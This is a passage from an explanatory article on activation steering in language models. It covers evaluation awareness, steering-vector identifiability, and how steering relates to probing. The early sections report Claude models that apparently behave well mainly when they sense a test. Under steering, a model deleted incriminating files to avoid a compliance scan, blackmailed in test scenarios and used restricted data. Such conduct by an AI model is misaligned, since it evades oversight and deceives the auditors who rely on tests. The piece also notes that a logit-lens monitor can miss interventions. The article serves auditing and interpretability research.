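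The researchers first trained the model on documents saying that it uses type hints during tests but not in deployment, and that a particular cue is a sure sign of a test. They then strengthened the habit in test settings with expert iteration, which trains a model on the best of its own answers. The resulting model wrote more type hints in tests than in deployment.

Steering made the model write code as it did in deployment, even when the cue was present. Hua and colleagues had computed the vector from the original model, before this training, so it couldn't have been derived from examples of the new habit. An auditor would also have to work without examples of a behaviour that the model has so far hidden.

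This is the best evidence that the method can work. Type hints have no obvious connection to honesty or refusal, so an accidental overlap with one of those traits is an unlikely explanation. But the researchers had tied the type-hint habit directly to test recognition. A commercial model's good behaviour may depend only partly on test recognition, and the vector that suppresses this recognition may also affect the behaviour's other causes.

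### The audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5

Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card*, the model's 2025 safety report, describes such an audit. The model often remarked that a scenario looked like a test, and it rarely misbehaved when it said so. Anthropic's researchers trained a sparse autoencoder on the middle layer and compared an early version of the model with the final one. Several of the ten features whose activity had grown most on tests for misaligned behaviour were features for fake or fictional content.

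The researchers then chose 14 vectors that might represent evaluation awareness. Ten were sparse autoencoder features, with labels such as "fake or suspicious content" and "living in a simulation or dream". Each of the other four came from a single pair of prompts, such as "The following is a fictional scenario" and "The following is a real scenario". The researchers steered against each vector at every token.

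The researchers set the steering strengths by trial and error, looking for the largest effect without serious damage, and used a classifier to discard garbled transcripts. The table gives the results on three sets of scenarios that offered the model a chance to misbehave. The honeypots were artificial scenarios in which the model could serve its own interests by doing something bad, such as deleting evidence against itself.

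| | Honeypots | Research sabotage | Financial crimes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated awareness, unsteered | over 80% | 100% | 10% |
| Misaligned actions, unsteered | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Misaligned actions, steered | 0% to 9% | up to a few percent | 0% |
| Misaligned actions by the older Claude Sonnet 4 | about 11% | over 40% | |

Every vector reduced stated awareness on the honeypots, but only some led to misaligned actions. To check whether general disturbance caused these effects, the researchers steered with ten random features of the same length as the chosen ones. The random features reduced stated awareness less and produced no misaligned actions.

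On the honeypots, the most effective vector undid most of the newer model's 11-point improvement over Claude Sonnet 4. On research sabotage, the vectors undid only a few points of an improvement of more than 40. Anthropic concludes that evaluation awareness explains part, but not all, of the newer model's improvement. The honeypots closely resembled scenarios from the model's training, so it may have learned to recognise them especially well.

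One transcript shows why it is hard to tell how steering changes behavior. Claude learned from a company's emails that a compliance scan would expose its misconduct, and that it could delete the incriminating files during a maintenance window without the deletion being logged. Without steering, Claude refused to delete them and didn't mention a test. With steering against a "testing" vector, it completed its routine tasks and then deleted the files without discussing whether it should. Claude may have originally refused because it was aware of being tested but didn't say so. But Anthropic also suggests that steering may have made Claude inclined to take every available action, or may have weakened its reasoning.

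In longer audits, where another model plays out a scenario over many turns, weakened reasoning seems a less likely explanation. The researchers steered the model at a lower strength in 50 of these scenarios, and the strongest effects clearly exceeded those of random features. In one case, the steered model trained a system on user data marked "DO NOT USE" and wrote that doing so violated the policy, so it evidently still understood the rule. Mostly, the model misbehaved by going along with a harmful situation, and the researchers saw little sign of it pursuing harmful goals of its own. Steering never raised the rate of concerning behaviour above that of Claude Sonnet 4 or Claude Opus 4.1.

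Anthropic also looked for evidence that didn't depend on steering. The researchers sampled ten answers from the early version of the model to each of the 100 honeypots and kept those that didn't mention a test. Among these, the activity of the awareness features predicted misalignment slightly better than chance. This supports the view that the features matter when the model isn't being steered, though they explain little of the variation between answers.

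### Later Claude models

Steering Claude Opus 4.6 away from awareness of being tested had modest effects. According to the passages of its system card that the blogger thezvi quotes in *Claude Opus 4.6*, the model cooperated somewhat more with misuse and with harmful system prompts, and results on other tests changed little. Anthropic offers two interpretations. The model may be more willing to assist misuse in real deployment than the tests suggest. Or checking for a test may be part of how the model recognises misuse, in which case it would also do this, and refuse, in real conversations. Thezvi remarks that it shouldn't be very hard to find out which is right.

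thezvi also reads the card as showing that steering lowered stated awareness without much effect on the unstated kind. If so, the modest change in behaviour could be an underestimate, because most of the awareness was still there.

By June 2026, Anthropic had reported in the system card for Claude Sonnet 5 that stated awareness of being tested was significantly higher than in earlier models, but that its effects on behaviour had so far been modest. According to the November system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, a judge using readings of the model's internal activity found that test awareness had shaped a concrete choice in 43% of audit transcripts, compared with 36% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 35% for Mythos 5.1.

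The 43% figure doesn't show whether the choices got better or worse. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) criticises the card for giving little or no estimate of the direction or size of awareness's effect on the model's behaviour. Comparing behaviour with and without steering, as was done for Sonnet 4.5, could provide such an estimate, provided that the steering changes only the awareness.

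### A vector about bookshelves

In 2026, the UK AI Security Institute's Model Transparency Team tested that condition on GLM-5, a large Chinese model with public weights. Smith's AI-generated news summary, *UK AISI Team Finds Control Steering Vectors Skew GLM-5 Alignment Tests*, describes the work. The team copied the method Anthropic had used on Opus 4.6 and applied it to a scenario in which the model could blackmail someone. Some of the steering vectors contrasted evaluation with deployment. Others came from sentences unrelated to testing or ethics, such as "She placed the book on the bottom shelf" and the same sentence with "top shelf".

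The bookshelf vector changed the blackmail rate about as much as a vector designed to suppress evaluation awareness. Steering towards "bottom shelf" typically led to blackmail, while steering towards "top shelf" led to none, and the model frequently stated that it was in a test. The team had monitored mathematics and tool-use scores to rule out severe damage, so normal scores evidently don't make a steering result trustworthy.

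Suppose an audit finds that steering against awareness raises the blackmail rate from 20% to 50%. If vectors from unrelated sentences change the rate by no more than 5 percentage points, the rise must come from something specific to the awareness vector. If several of them raise or lower the rate by 30 points, the auditor would have had a fair chance of seeing the same rise with an unrelated vector.

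The number of control vectors matters as well. If an awareness vector were no different from n controls, it would still have the largest effect of all by luck with probability

1 / (n + 1)

With ten controls this is about 9%, and getting it down to 5% takes 19 controls. An auditor who tries 14 awareness vectors and reports the most effective one needs even more. The Sonnet 4.5 result is stronger than this calculation suggests, because several awareness vectors produced misaligned actions and none of the ten controls did. But those controls were all sparse autoencoder features. The four vectors made from pairs of prompts had different lengths, and Anthropic didn't compare them with vectors from unrelated pairs, the comparison that caused problems in GLM-5.

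The replication doesn't show that evaluation awareness is harmless, because the bookshelf vector may have worked by changing awareness, for reasons unrelated to books. It moved stated awareness and blackmail in opposite directions, as a real awareness vector would be expected to. The replication team still thinks Anthropic's experiments probably reveal real changes in behaviour under test, but wants more evidence before anyone bases a safety claim on them.

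Other results from GLM-5 were also hard to interpret. Increasing a vector's strength sometimes reversed its effect. A single vector could reduce stated awareness of being tested and also make the model behave better in the answers that didn't mention a test. The team had some early success with vectors that changed the apparent purpose of the test, such as from measuring safety to measuring capability. These may have worked at least as well as trying to convince the model that there was no test.

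### Awareness and refusal in the same neurons

Even a vector that outperforms every control may work through something other than awareness. Li and colleagues found that vectors for apparently unrelated traits can overlap with refusal. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal Through Neuron-Level Intervention* (Feng, Minegishi and colleagues, 2026) looks for the same overlap between evaluation awareness and refusal, mainly in QwQ-32B, a reasoning model from Alibaba.

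They collected reasoning texts in which the model remarked on being tested, and compared each neuron's activity in the sentences containing those remarks with its activity in the rest of the same text. They ranked the neurons by the size of the difference. To suppress awareness, they held each of the top neurons at its average activity in the other sentences. For a neuron with activity a, output vector w and average activity m, this adds (m − a)w to the residual stream.

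Doing this to 5,000 neurons cut the rate of stated awareness to at most 1.4%, from between 12.6% and 51.8% depending on the model and the test. Doing it to the same number of random neurons in the same layers had little effect, and scores on general ability tests didn't change. QwQ-32B also refused fewer harmful requests.

Feng and colleagues found that noticing the test is at most part of the reason the model refuses. Refusals also fell in answers that had never mentioned a test, and the loss of sentences about testing accounted for only 4% to 10% of the decrease. The neurons themselves push towards refusal. One of them made words such as "refuse" and "avoid" more likely, although only 3 of the 147 sentences used to find the neurons contained explicit refusals.

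To measure the overlap, the researchers repeated the intervention but removed the part of each change that lay along the refusal direction, as Li and colleagues had done with steering vectors. Stated awareness stayed low, and about half of the lost refusals came back. Roughly half of the apparent effect of awareness on refusal therefore came from the intervention suppressing refusal directly. An auditor who measured only the total drop in refusals would have overestimated how much the model's good behaviour depended on noticing the test.

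The remaining half could reflect reduced awareness, or it could come from other parts of the refusal mechanism. Measuring awareness that the model doesn't state would help distinguish these explanations. Feng and colleagues tried to do this with a linear probe trained to tell test situations from deployment. The probe worked moderately well, scoring 0.814 where 0.5 is chance. Before the model began reasoning, holding 30,000 awareness neurons at their averages lowered the probe's reading by 1.98. But holding 30,000 random neurons at their averages lowered it by 1.07, so more than half of the drop wasn't specific to the awareness neurons.

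The study also compared three training stages of OLMo 3, an open model. Stated awareness was similar after the first two stages and much higher after the last, which used reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. The number of awareness neurons rose as well. Anthropic had also found that the features for fake content grew stronger during the later training of Claude Sonnet 4.5. So auditors will probably face this problem more often as companies do more of this kind of training.

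### Separating the explanations

When steering against awareness makes a model misbehave, there are at least three possible causes, and each calls for a different check.

| Possible cause | Check |
|---|---|
| The model no longer takes the situation for a test | Make the scenario more or less obviously a test, without steering, and see whether behaviour changes in the same way |
| Steering has disturbed the model in general | Steer equally hard with many vectors made the same way from unrelated sentences |
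| The vector also acts on another trait, such as refusal | Remove the part of the vector that overlaps with that trait and steer again |

Changing the scenario is the most direct check on awareness, and it needs no access to the model's internals. The line that peralice added is one example. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* describes removing text instead. In scenarios that tempt an AI agent to misbehave, deleting system prompt instructions about the model's own thinking eliminated awareness, even in capable models. In the same study, awareness depended more on whether the task was plausible than on how realistic the scenario looked. An auditor could make such edits until the model stops noticing the test, then compare its behaviour with the steered result. Agreement between the two would be good evidence, because a rewritten prompt and a steering vector are unlikely to have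 the same side effects.

Overlap with another trait is the hardest cause to exclude, since the auditor has to guess which trait to look for. In the discussion of *steering towards automated grading degrades alignment*, a commenter suggests that Qwen associates the word "human" with honest and cooperative behaviour. Steering the model away from the idea of a human grader would then also steer it away from honesty, whatever it concluded about the test. Feng and colleagues could remove the refusal component because earlier research had found a refusal direction. If nobody has found a direction for the trait, an auditor can instead apply the vector in conversations the model already treats as real. The model has little test awareness to remove in these conversations, so if it still starts to misbehave, the loss of awareness isn't the main cause.

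## Many vectors with one effect, and one vector with four

In GLM-5, a vector about bookshelves changed the blackmail rate about as much as a vector against evaluation awareness. Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026) argue in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* that no steering vector is identifiable, meaning that observed behaviour cannot single it out, because infinitely many others have the same effect. If they are right, such coincidences should be common. Hewitt (2026) reports the reverse problem in *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, where a single direction steers for four different tasks depending on how strongly it is applied.

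### The null-space argument

Venkatesh and Kurapath treat the later layers as approximately linear, which is reasonable for small changes to an activation. The Jacobian matrix, J, maps such a change to the resulting change in the logits. It has one row for each token in the vocabulary and one column for each number in the activation. Steering with αv therefore changes the logits by about αJv.

Suppose that a direction u has no effect on the logits, so Ju = 0. Then

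J(v + u) = Jv + Ju = Jv

and v + u has the same effect as v. So do v + 2u, v − 5u and every other such combination. The directions with Ju = 0 make up the null space of J. The proof counts v and 2v as the same vector, because doubling α has the same effect as doubling v.

For a small example, take activations of three numbers, a vocabulary of two tokens and this Jacobian:

| | First number | Second number | Third number |
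|---|---|---|---|
| First logit | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Second logit | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The first logit changes by the first number plus the third, and the second logit by the second number plus the third. For u = (1, 1, −1) both sums are zero. Three different vectors then have the same effect:

| Vector | Change in first logit | Change in second logit |
|---|---|---|
| v = (2, 1, 0) | 2 + 0 = 2 | 1 + 0 = 1 |
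| v + u = (3, 2, −1) | 3 − 1 = 2 | 2 − 1 = 1 |
| v − 2u = (0, −1, 2) | 0 + 2 = 2 | −1 + 2 = 1 |

The vectors v and v − 2u have the same length and a cosine similarity of −0.2. If the first coordinate represented honesty, v would have a large honesty component and v − 2u would have none, but both would produce the same logits.

### Does a real model have a null space?

The example must have a null space because its activation has more numbers than its vocabulary has tokens. In real language models, the vocabulary is larger than the activation. Venkatesh and Kurapath put typical vocabularies at about 50,000 tokens and activations at 2,000 to 8,000 numbers. The matrix that maps activations to tokens then has more rows than columns, so it can have a null space but doesn't need to. Venkatesh and Kurapath acknowledge this and rely on evidence that most directions have very little effect in practice.

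An exact null space is probably tiny. In *Dynamics of the Transformer Residual Stream*, Fernando and Guitchounts (2026) computed the Jacobian of every layer of Llama 3.1 8B on 1,000 Wikipedia passages. The ratio between the most and the least that a layer stretches any direction was typically between a hundred and a million. If a direction had no effect, the ratio would be infinite. However, the final normalisation discards the length of the last activation, so on any one prompt, about one direction in 4,096 has no effect on the next token, to a first approximation.

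The evidence for an approximate null space is much stronger. Fernando and Guitchounts multiplied the layers' Jacobians together and found that the effective rank, roughly the number of directions that carry most of the effect, was about 436 for the last layer alone and 6.7 for all 32 layers. *Shaped SAEs* (2026) reports a similar concentration at layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. But if u has a hundredth of v's effect per unit of length, adding one unit of u is hard to notice, while adding a hundred units changes the output about as much as one unit of v does. An approximate null space therefore gives many vectors that are nearly equivalent to v, but not the infinite line of them that the proof describes.

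The proof also holds only if u has no effect on any prompt, and J depends on the prompt. Suppose that on a second prompt the first logit changes by the vector's first number alone, while the second logit follows the same rule as before. On that prompt, v changes the logits by (2, 1) and v + u changes them by (3, 1), so their effects differ. In this example, no two vectors have the same effect on both prompts.

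Real Jacobians do vary in this way. *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* (Ostrow, Qian and colleagues, 2026) shows that the average Jacobian over many contexts need not resemble any of the individual ones. It gives the example of a line such as "today is opposite day", which changes how a model has to process everything else. Testing on more varied prompts can therefore rule out some vectors that look equivalent on a few prompts.

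### Tests on Llama and Qwen

Venkatesh and Kurapath tested their prediction on Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 3B with five traits: formality, politeness, sentiment, truthfulness and agreeableness. For each trait, they computed v as a difference of means from 50 pairs of prompts and applied it at the middle layer. They compared v alone with v plus a random vector of length 1 at right angles to it, using 100 new prompts. Existing classifiers scored the answers for the trait.

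They measured the gap with Cohen's d, the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of the scores, and treated anything below 0.2 as negligible. With ten random vectors per trait, the average d was 0.119 for Llama and 0.131 for Qwen. If the answers vary independently, two identical treatments would differ by about 0.11 by chance, so these averages show almost no sign of a difference. The scores also stayed close together at coefficients up to 3.

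Other tests gave less clear results. With 50 random vectors per trait, the average effect was 0.24 to 0.29 for sentiment in both models and for politeness in Llama. On some prompts, Cohen's d reached about 0.7 for truthfulness and agreeableness, a fairly large effect. The paper attributes this to classifiers whose scores vary more on these traits. But Cohen's d is calculated by dividing by the spread of the scores, so more variation should make it smaller.

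### How long was the added vector?

The main test could show small differences even without a null space. The random vector had length 1, but v was a raw difference of means, which can be much longer. If v has length 10, the sum of the two has length 10.05 and a cosine similarity of 0.995 to v, so the test compares two nearly identical vectors.

Adding a random vector to v also leaves all of v in place. Raj found that random vectors of the same length as the steering vector hardly changed behaviour on average. We would therefore expect v plus a random vector to have much the same effect as v, even if only one direction in the model controlled the trait.

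In an appendix, Venkatesh and Kurapath report scaling the added vector to the same length as v and measuring how far it moved the logits for the next token. A vector in the null space wouldn't move them at all. The added vector moved them 85% to 105% as far as v did in Qwen, and 54% to 84% as far in Llama.

The paper still counts this as support, because replacing v with a random vector of the same length moved the logits further. But the replacement both removes v and adds the random vector. Two equal changes at right angles combine to 1.41 times the size of either one, so the addition alone should move the logits about 71% as far as the replacement, even with no null space. In Qwen, it moved them 67% to 73% as far. In Llama, it moved them 47% to 68% as far, which fits the same calculation because v had a larger effect there than the random vector did.

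The classifier scores and the logits are consistent if a random vector changes which words the model uses without making the text more or less formal on average. The vectors would then have equivalent effects on the classifier scores, even though they lead the model to write different text.

The paper's estimate of the size of the null space has a different weakness. Venkatesh and Kurapath recorded activations on 200 prompts and counted the directions in which they varied noticeably, about 60 of 4,096 in Llama. This shows which directions the activations vary in, but not which directions affect the later layers. If each prompt supplies one activation, 200 prompts can vary in at most 199 directions, so at least 95% of the space would appear unused in any model of this width. The researchers acknowledge that they did not check whether the unused directions are the ones with no effect.

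### Two sentiment vectors

Their comparison of two ways to make a vector avoids the problem of near copies. One vector was the difference of means, and the other was the first principal component, the direction in which activations on the same prompts varied most. Across the two models and five traits, the cosine similarity between the two vectors ranged from −0.54 to 0.32, yet Cohen's d never exceeded about 0.25. For sentiment in Llama, the vectors were about 123° apart and d was 0.19.

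Similar scores could also mean that neither vector had much effect. The reported figures compare one steered text with another, not with unsteered text. If neither vector changed the sentiment, the scores would match regardless of the angle between the vectors.

The second vector is particularly doubtful. A principal component has no natural sign, so the calculation could just as well have returned the opposite vector, with a cosine similarity of +0.54. If steering with that opposite vector gave the same sentiment score, the direction of the push wouldn't matter. A principal component also normally has length 1, so the push may be weak unless someone rescales the vector. Testing with no steering and with the second vector reversed would show whether the two vectors really are different ways of controlling sentiment.

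### Eight hundred vectors for writing code

Better evidence for many vectors with one effect comes from a 2024 experiment on Qwen1.5 1.8B Chat, whose activations hold 2,048 numbers. A researcher started with a vector at layer 8 that made the model answer in Python code, even when asked how to build a bomb. The researcher then used gradient descent, which improves a vector in many small steps, to find a second vector at right angles to the first that produced similar activations at layer 16. Each further vector had to be at right angles to all the earlier ones.

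More than 800 of these vectors made the model write code, mostly in Python. The search used a single prompt, but the effect carried over to other prompts. The vectors differed greatly from one another. They had to be longer than the original, with lengths of about 20 instead of 7. When the researcher shortened some of them to 7, the model refused the request as usual.

Geometry explains part of this. Suppose the later layers respond only to the first number in an activation of four numbers. The following vectors are all at right angles to one another, yet each has a first number of 1:

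(1, 1, 1, 1), (1, 1, −1, −1), (1, −1, 1, −1), (1, −1, −1, 1)

Each of these vectors has length 2, whereas (1, 0, 0, 0) has the same effect with length 1. In general, n equally long vectors of this kind must be at least √n times as long as the shortest vector that works, or about 28 times as long for 800 vectors. Each of the 800 vectors could therefore contain a small component along a single direction for code and a large component that has little effect on the later layers.

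But this explanation fails one test. Averaging the vectors preserves the part they share, so if only that part mattered, the average should also produce code. Instead, the average of the first 20 vectors produced a refusal. When the researcher scaled such averages back up to the length of a single vector, they did produce code. The layers in between must therefore respond to more than the amount of one shared direction, and their response isn't simply linear.

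### Hewitt's two experiments

In the first experiment, Hewitt trained one direction v to steer for four different tasks depending on its coefficient, so that α₁v steers for one task, α₂v for a second, and so on. In the second experiment, v₁ and v₂ each steer for a different task, but v₁ + v₂ steers for an unrelated third task.

Hewitt found these vectors by gradient descent. The training data pair each prompt with a chosen answer that performs the task, such as a description of a weekly trip to the corner shop in a negative tone. The objective combines two terms, which can be written schematically as

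loss = −log p(chosen answer | prompt, αv) + λ · KL

The first term falls as the steered model gives the chosen answer more probability. KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another. A KL penalty normally keeps the steered model's output close to the original model's, so that the vector has little effect beyond the task. λ sets the penalty's weight. The first experiment uses the same v for all four tasks, each with its own α.

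Hewitt claims that each coefficient steers only for its own task. Measuring this selectivity means scoring the answers for all four tasks at all four coefficients, with a language model judging negative tone. Of the 16 results, only the four where the coefficient matches the task should be high. If Hewitt had checked only those four, a vector that produced every behaviour at every strength would also have passed. Likewise, the sum in the second experiment has to produce the third task's behaviour without the first two.

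### How a change in length can change the task

A few neurons are enough to produce this kind of effect. Many neurons stay close to zero until their input passes a threshold. Write r(x) for a neuron that outputs x when x is positive and zero otherwise, and suppose two behaviours depend on the coefficient as follows:

A = r(α) − 2r(α − 1) + r(α − 2)

B = r(α − 1) − 2r(α − 2) + r(α − 3)

| α | A | B |
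|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 |

At α = 1 only behaviour A appears, and at α = 2 only behaviour B. Each further behaviour needs just one more neuron.

The same method works for sums. Let x and y be the amounts of v₁ and v₂, and suppose the first behaviour is r(x) − r(x + y − 1), the second is r(y) − r(x + y − 1), and the third is r(x + y − 1). Then one unit of either vector alone produces only its own behaviour, and one unit of each together produces only the third. A real model has many thousands of neurons, so training can make use of many thresholds. This shows how such vectors are possible, but not that Hewitt's work in exactly this way.

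Competition between words can also change a vector's effect as its strength grows, as when it made "joyful" replace "fun" in the four-word example. But it poorly explains a switch between tasks that could appear in the same answer, since the model can do something else without dropping a negative tone.

An operator can't assume that a larger coefficient will give more of the same behaviour. Bigelow and colleagues found orderly S-curves for ordinary vectors within a limited range, so the assumption often holds. But good results at α = 1 and α = 3 don't guarantee a good result at α = 2, and larger values can cause problems other than the eventual loss of the prompt's influence. Operators should test the coefficient they will use and nearby values, and test any two vectors together before using both.

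### Do ordinary vectors add up?

Ordinary vectors can also work badly when combined. In *Extending Activation Steering to Broad Skills and Multiple Behaviours*, van der Weij, Poesio and Schoots (2024) made CAA vectors for five behaviours in Llama 2 7B Chat: short-sightedness, wealth-seeking, agreeableness, political sycophancy and opposition to immigration. Each vector except the one for sycophancy worked on its own. The researchers then summed or averaged the five vectors, with or without first scaling each by the coefficient that had suited it, and either added or subtracted the merged vector.

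Only short-sightedness still shifted substantially in the intended direction. Adding the merged vector generally lowered the score for opposition to immigration, and subtracting it raised the score. Some combinations made the model give nearly the same answer to every question.

This is weaker evidence against addition than Hewitt's second experiment. An average of five vectors contains only a fifth of each, while a sum may steer the model too strongly. The reversal could even follow from addition if, for example, the agreeableness vector points partly away from opposition to immigration. When van der Weij and colleagues instead applied each vector at its own layer, short-sightedness and wealth-seeking changed about as much as when each was steered alone, but the other behaviours responded less reliably or not at all.

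### Are trained vectors unnatural?

A defender of the linear representation hypothesis could object that Hewitt built these vectors rather than finding them in the model. Gradient descent can search every possible direction for one with strange effects, and that direction may not correspond to any concept. On this view, a difference of means or a sparse autoencoder feature is more natural because it comes from the model's activations.

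Hewitt disagrees, arguing that an average of activations in a high-dimensional space is also an odd object, and that vectors trained by gradient descent steer better while preserving text quality. Hewitt asks anyone who relies on naturalness to define it precisely and show that the definition excludes these counterexamples, but accepts that such a definition may exist.

This is a fair answer to a vague appeal to naturalness, but steering well isn't evidence that a vector represents a concept. Training rewards any response in the later layers that raises the score, even a response to activations that no ordinary text would produce. One could call a push natural if it moves the activation to a point that ordinary text also reaches. A difference of means at a moderate coefficient would often qualify, because it is the average gap between two sets of real activations. In the cheerfulness example,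 the push to (6, 4) would qualify, but the push to (12, 7) would not.

Researchers could test Hewitt's vector against this definition by comparing the steered activations with a large sample of ordinary ones. If all four lengths of v keep the activations within the usual range, the objection fails. If only the shortest does, the experiment mainly measures what happens outside that range.

The dispute matters less for control than for theory. ReFT-r1, the best steering method in AxBench, also trains its vectors, so an operator may well be using the kind of vector Hewitt studied. Nobody would deliberately train a vector to switch tasks when its strength changes, but ordinary training can rule this out only at the strengths it covers. Hewitt therefore recommends evaluating vectors thoroughly rather than relying on linearity.

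### Linearity as an approximation

Both results are consistent with concepts having directions. Hewitt's counterexamples refute the claim that every direction keeps its meaning whatever the vector's length and whatever other vectors are added to it, but Hewitt accepts that some directions may be linear in some contexts. Bhattarai and Alhanai consider the evidence for approximately linear directions overwhelming, but note that the hypothesis doesn't imply that each concept has a unique direction at right angles to the others.

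The null-space argument weakens some versions of the linear representation hypothesis more than others. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) describes the hypothesis as a family of claims that differ in which representations they treat as the same. A version that treats v and v + u as the same whenever they have the same effect is consistent with everything Venkatesh and Kurapath prove. But if honesty is supposed to be one particular vector, researchers need evidence beyond behaviour to identify it.

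Measurements by Ostrow and colleagues suggest that a linear approximation is more accurate for some directions than for others. In four open models, they ranked directions by how strongly the averaged Jacobian carries them to the output. They then used new text to measure the size of each direction's effect and its consistency between contexts. The top-ranked directions had larger and more consistent effects than random ones, and both measures declined steadily down the ranking. Since a Jacobian describes only small changes, even a top-ranked direction could behave differently under strong steering.

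## What a successful steer shows about the model's own computation

When a vector labeled "refusal" makes a model refuse, it is tempting to conclude that the model represents refusal along that vector and relies on it when deciding whether to answer. That conclusion combines three claims:

- Control: adding v changes the behaviour.
- Information: the model's activations carry information about the behaviour along v.
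- Use: the model normally relies on v to produce the behaviour.

An invented model shows how these can differ. Its activations are (1, 1, 0) on harmful requests and (0, 0, 0) on harmless ones. Its later layers produce a refusal if the sum of the first and third numbers exceeds 0.4, and the second number has no effect.

| Direction | Adding it causes refusal | It carries information about harm | The model uses it |
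|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0, 0) | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| (0, 1, 0) | No | Yes | No |
| (0, 0, 1) | Yes | No | No |
| (0, 1, 1) | Yes | Yes | No |

The direction (0, 1, 1) passes a reading test because the second number tracks harm, and it passes a steering test because changing the third number would change the answer. Yet the model never uses this direction, since the second number doesn't affect the answer and the third never changes in ordinary text.

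### The ladder of causal evidence

Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, match claims of this kind to evidence with a hierarchy from the causality researcher Judea Pearl. They illustrate its three levels with refusal:

| Question | What a positive answer supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Do certain activations go along with refusal? | Refusal is readable at this layer | Whether this layer computes refusal |
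| Does changing the activations change refusal? | Intervening here changes refusal on the tested prompts | Whether this is the refusal mechanism, and whether the effect holds on new jailbreaks |
| On this jailbroken prompt, would a given change have caused refusal? | It would have in this run | Whether it would on other prompts |

Evidence from one level doesn't establish a claim at the next. Suppose an early layer detects the word "bomb", and that detection both shifts the activation along v and triggers refusal by a separate route. A probe would then predict refusal very well from the activation along v, even though v doesn't cause the refusal.

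Steering belongs to the second level. It can rule out the "bomb" explanation, because the researcher changes the activation without changing the prompt. But Joshi and colleagues point out that v may still mix several concepts, may be one of many vectors with the same effect, or may work through a shortcut that the model doesn't ordinarily use. A successful steer shows that v is sufficient to change the behaviour, but not that it is necessary, since the model may produce the same behaviour by another route.

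Language models make the third level easier in one respect, because a researcher can rerun the same prompt with a different activation, while a doctor cannot do the same with a patient. But the researcher must also decide which other activations would have stayed the same, which is hard when the question is, for example, what the model would have done if it had not classified a request as harmful.

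Joshi and colleagues also compared the wording of 186 claims in 50 interpretability papers with the evidence behind them. About half allowed a stronger reading than the evidence supported. The count depends on how one reads verbs such as "encodes", so it measures loose wording more than false results.

### Readable information without control

People tend to take more risk after a paper loss, when a share they still hold has fallen, than after a realized loss, when they have sold the share. Walsh and Barkett (2026), in *Representation Without Control*, looked for this distinction in Gemma 3 4B. They computed a difference-of-means direction at layer 18 from 756 matched pairs of prompts. It separated realized outcomes from paper ones on new prompts, including 40 pairs written by a different model.

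They then steered along it while Gemma answered 648 casino and investment prompts by choosing a wager from 1 to 1,000 Swiss francs and a risk level from 1 to 5. The median change in both answers was zero at every steering strength. The average wager rose by 7 to 15 francs when they steered towards "realized", but it also rose by 12 francs when they steered the opposite way.

Without steering, a reading one standard deviation higher along the direction went with a wager only 5 francs larger, once Walsh and Barkett allowed for differences between prompts such as the subject and the amount at stake. Chance could easily explain a difference that small. Before this adjustment, the difference across all prompts was 84 francs, which had made the direction look important.

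The failure to steer is weaker evidence than it seems. The unsteered models in the study didn't reproduce the human pattern, so there may have been no effect for the direction to control. The steering may also have been too weak to test the idea properly. When the models were asked directly whether an outcome was realized, steering at a strength of +100 raised the share of "realized" answers only from 14% to 20%.

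*Lagged Coupling* (Xun, 2026) tracked reading and control during the training of six Pythia models, which have 160 million to 12 billion parameters and are openly available in versions saved at many stages of training. At eight stages, Xun trained linear probes to read the variable that determined the right answer on four kinds of task. From step 1,000 of 143,000, the probes scored at least 0.99, compared with 0.5 for chance. The largest model's own answers scored 0.52 at step 1,000 and reached 0.91 only at the end of training.

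Xun then added each probe's direction at length 1 and compared the change in the right answer's lead with the change from random directions of the same length. In 43 of the 48 combinations of model and stage, the probe's direction did no better or worse than random ones. It reduced the lead in four combinations, all within the first 2,000 steps, and increased it in one. With 48 comparisons, about two would cross Xun's threshold by chance, so the five exceptions are hard to interpret.

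Xun also measured the normal size of the activation's component along the probe's direction. In the largest model, it grew from 0.038 to 2.16 during training, so a push of length 1 was about 26 times the normal component at the first stage but less than half of it at the last. Some of the early harm may have come from pushing the model far outside its normal range. Later in training, the push was within that range and still had almost no effect, and Xun reports that stronger pushes didn't help either.

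The models may still have been steerable along another direction. A probe finds the direction that best separates its examples, but later layers may respond to a different one. In AxBench, too, linear probes detected concepts well and steered poorly. Xun's study is therefore good evidence against choosing a steering vector by how well it detects a concept, but weaker evidence about steering in general.

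### Control without readable answers

In *Steerable but Not Decodable*, Nadaf (2026) found that function vectors could steer a model to answers that weren't readable from its activations. Nadaf had expected the same failure as above, with readable answers that steering couldn't produce, but this was less common. Nadaf built vectors for 12 tasks, such as forming plurals and naming capitals, in six models, and read the answers with the logit lens, which converts an intermediate layer's activation into scores for every token as if it came from the final layer.

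A task counted as readable if the right token was among the top ten on more than 10% of examples at some layer. It counted as steerable if the vector produced the right answer on more than 10%. The 72 combinations of task and model divided as follows:

| | Steering works | Steering fails |
|---|---|---|
| Answer readable | 58 | 3 |
| Answer not readable | 10 | 1 |

In the base version of Llama 3.1 8B, the function vector for capitals produced the right answer 88% of the time, while the logit lens showed it at most 5.6% of the time. In Llama, the vectors worked best at around layers 2 to 8, but the answers became readable only at layers 28 to 32. When Nadaf applied the lens to the vectors themselves, the output was meaningless word fragments, even for vectors that succeeded over 90% of the time. Nadaf concludes that a function vector works like an instruction to perform a task, which the later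 layers carry out.

That conclusion is plausible, but the gap between steering and reading is probably smaller than these figures suggest. The lens was applied to the unsteered model. For capitals, its best score was 5.6%, at the last layer, where its output is the model's own prediction, so the score mostly means that the unsteered model wasn't about to name the capital. Nadaf also accepted a steered answer if the right word appeared anywhere in the first five tokens, but scored the lens only on the next token. And, as Nadaf acknowledges, the lens finds only information already in the format of the final layer. A trained probe might have found the country, the task or even the answer.

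The results still matter for monitoring because a monitor based on the lens could miss the intervention. In Llama, the lens detected the capital in at most 7.8% of cases after steering. In one Mistral model, by contrast, steering raised the lens's score for naming an object's colour from 1% to 92%.

### A reasoning vector that changed the label

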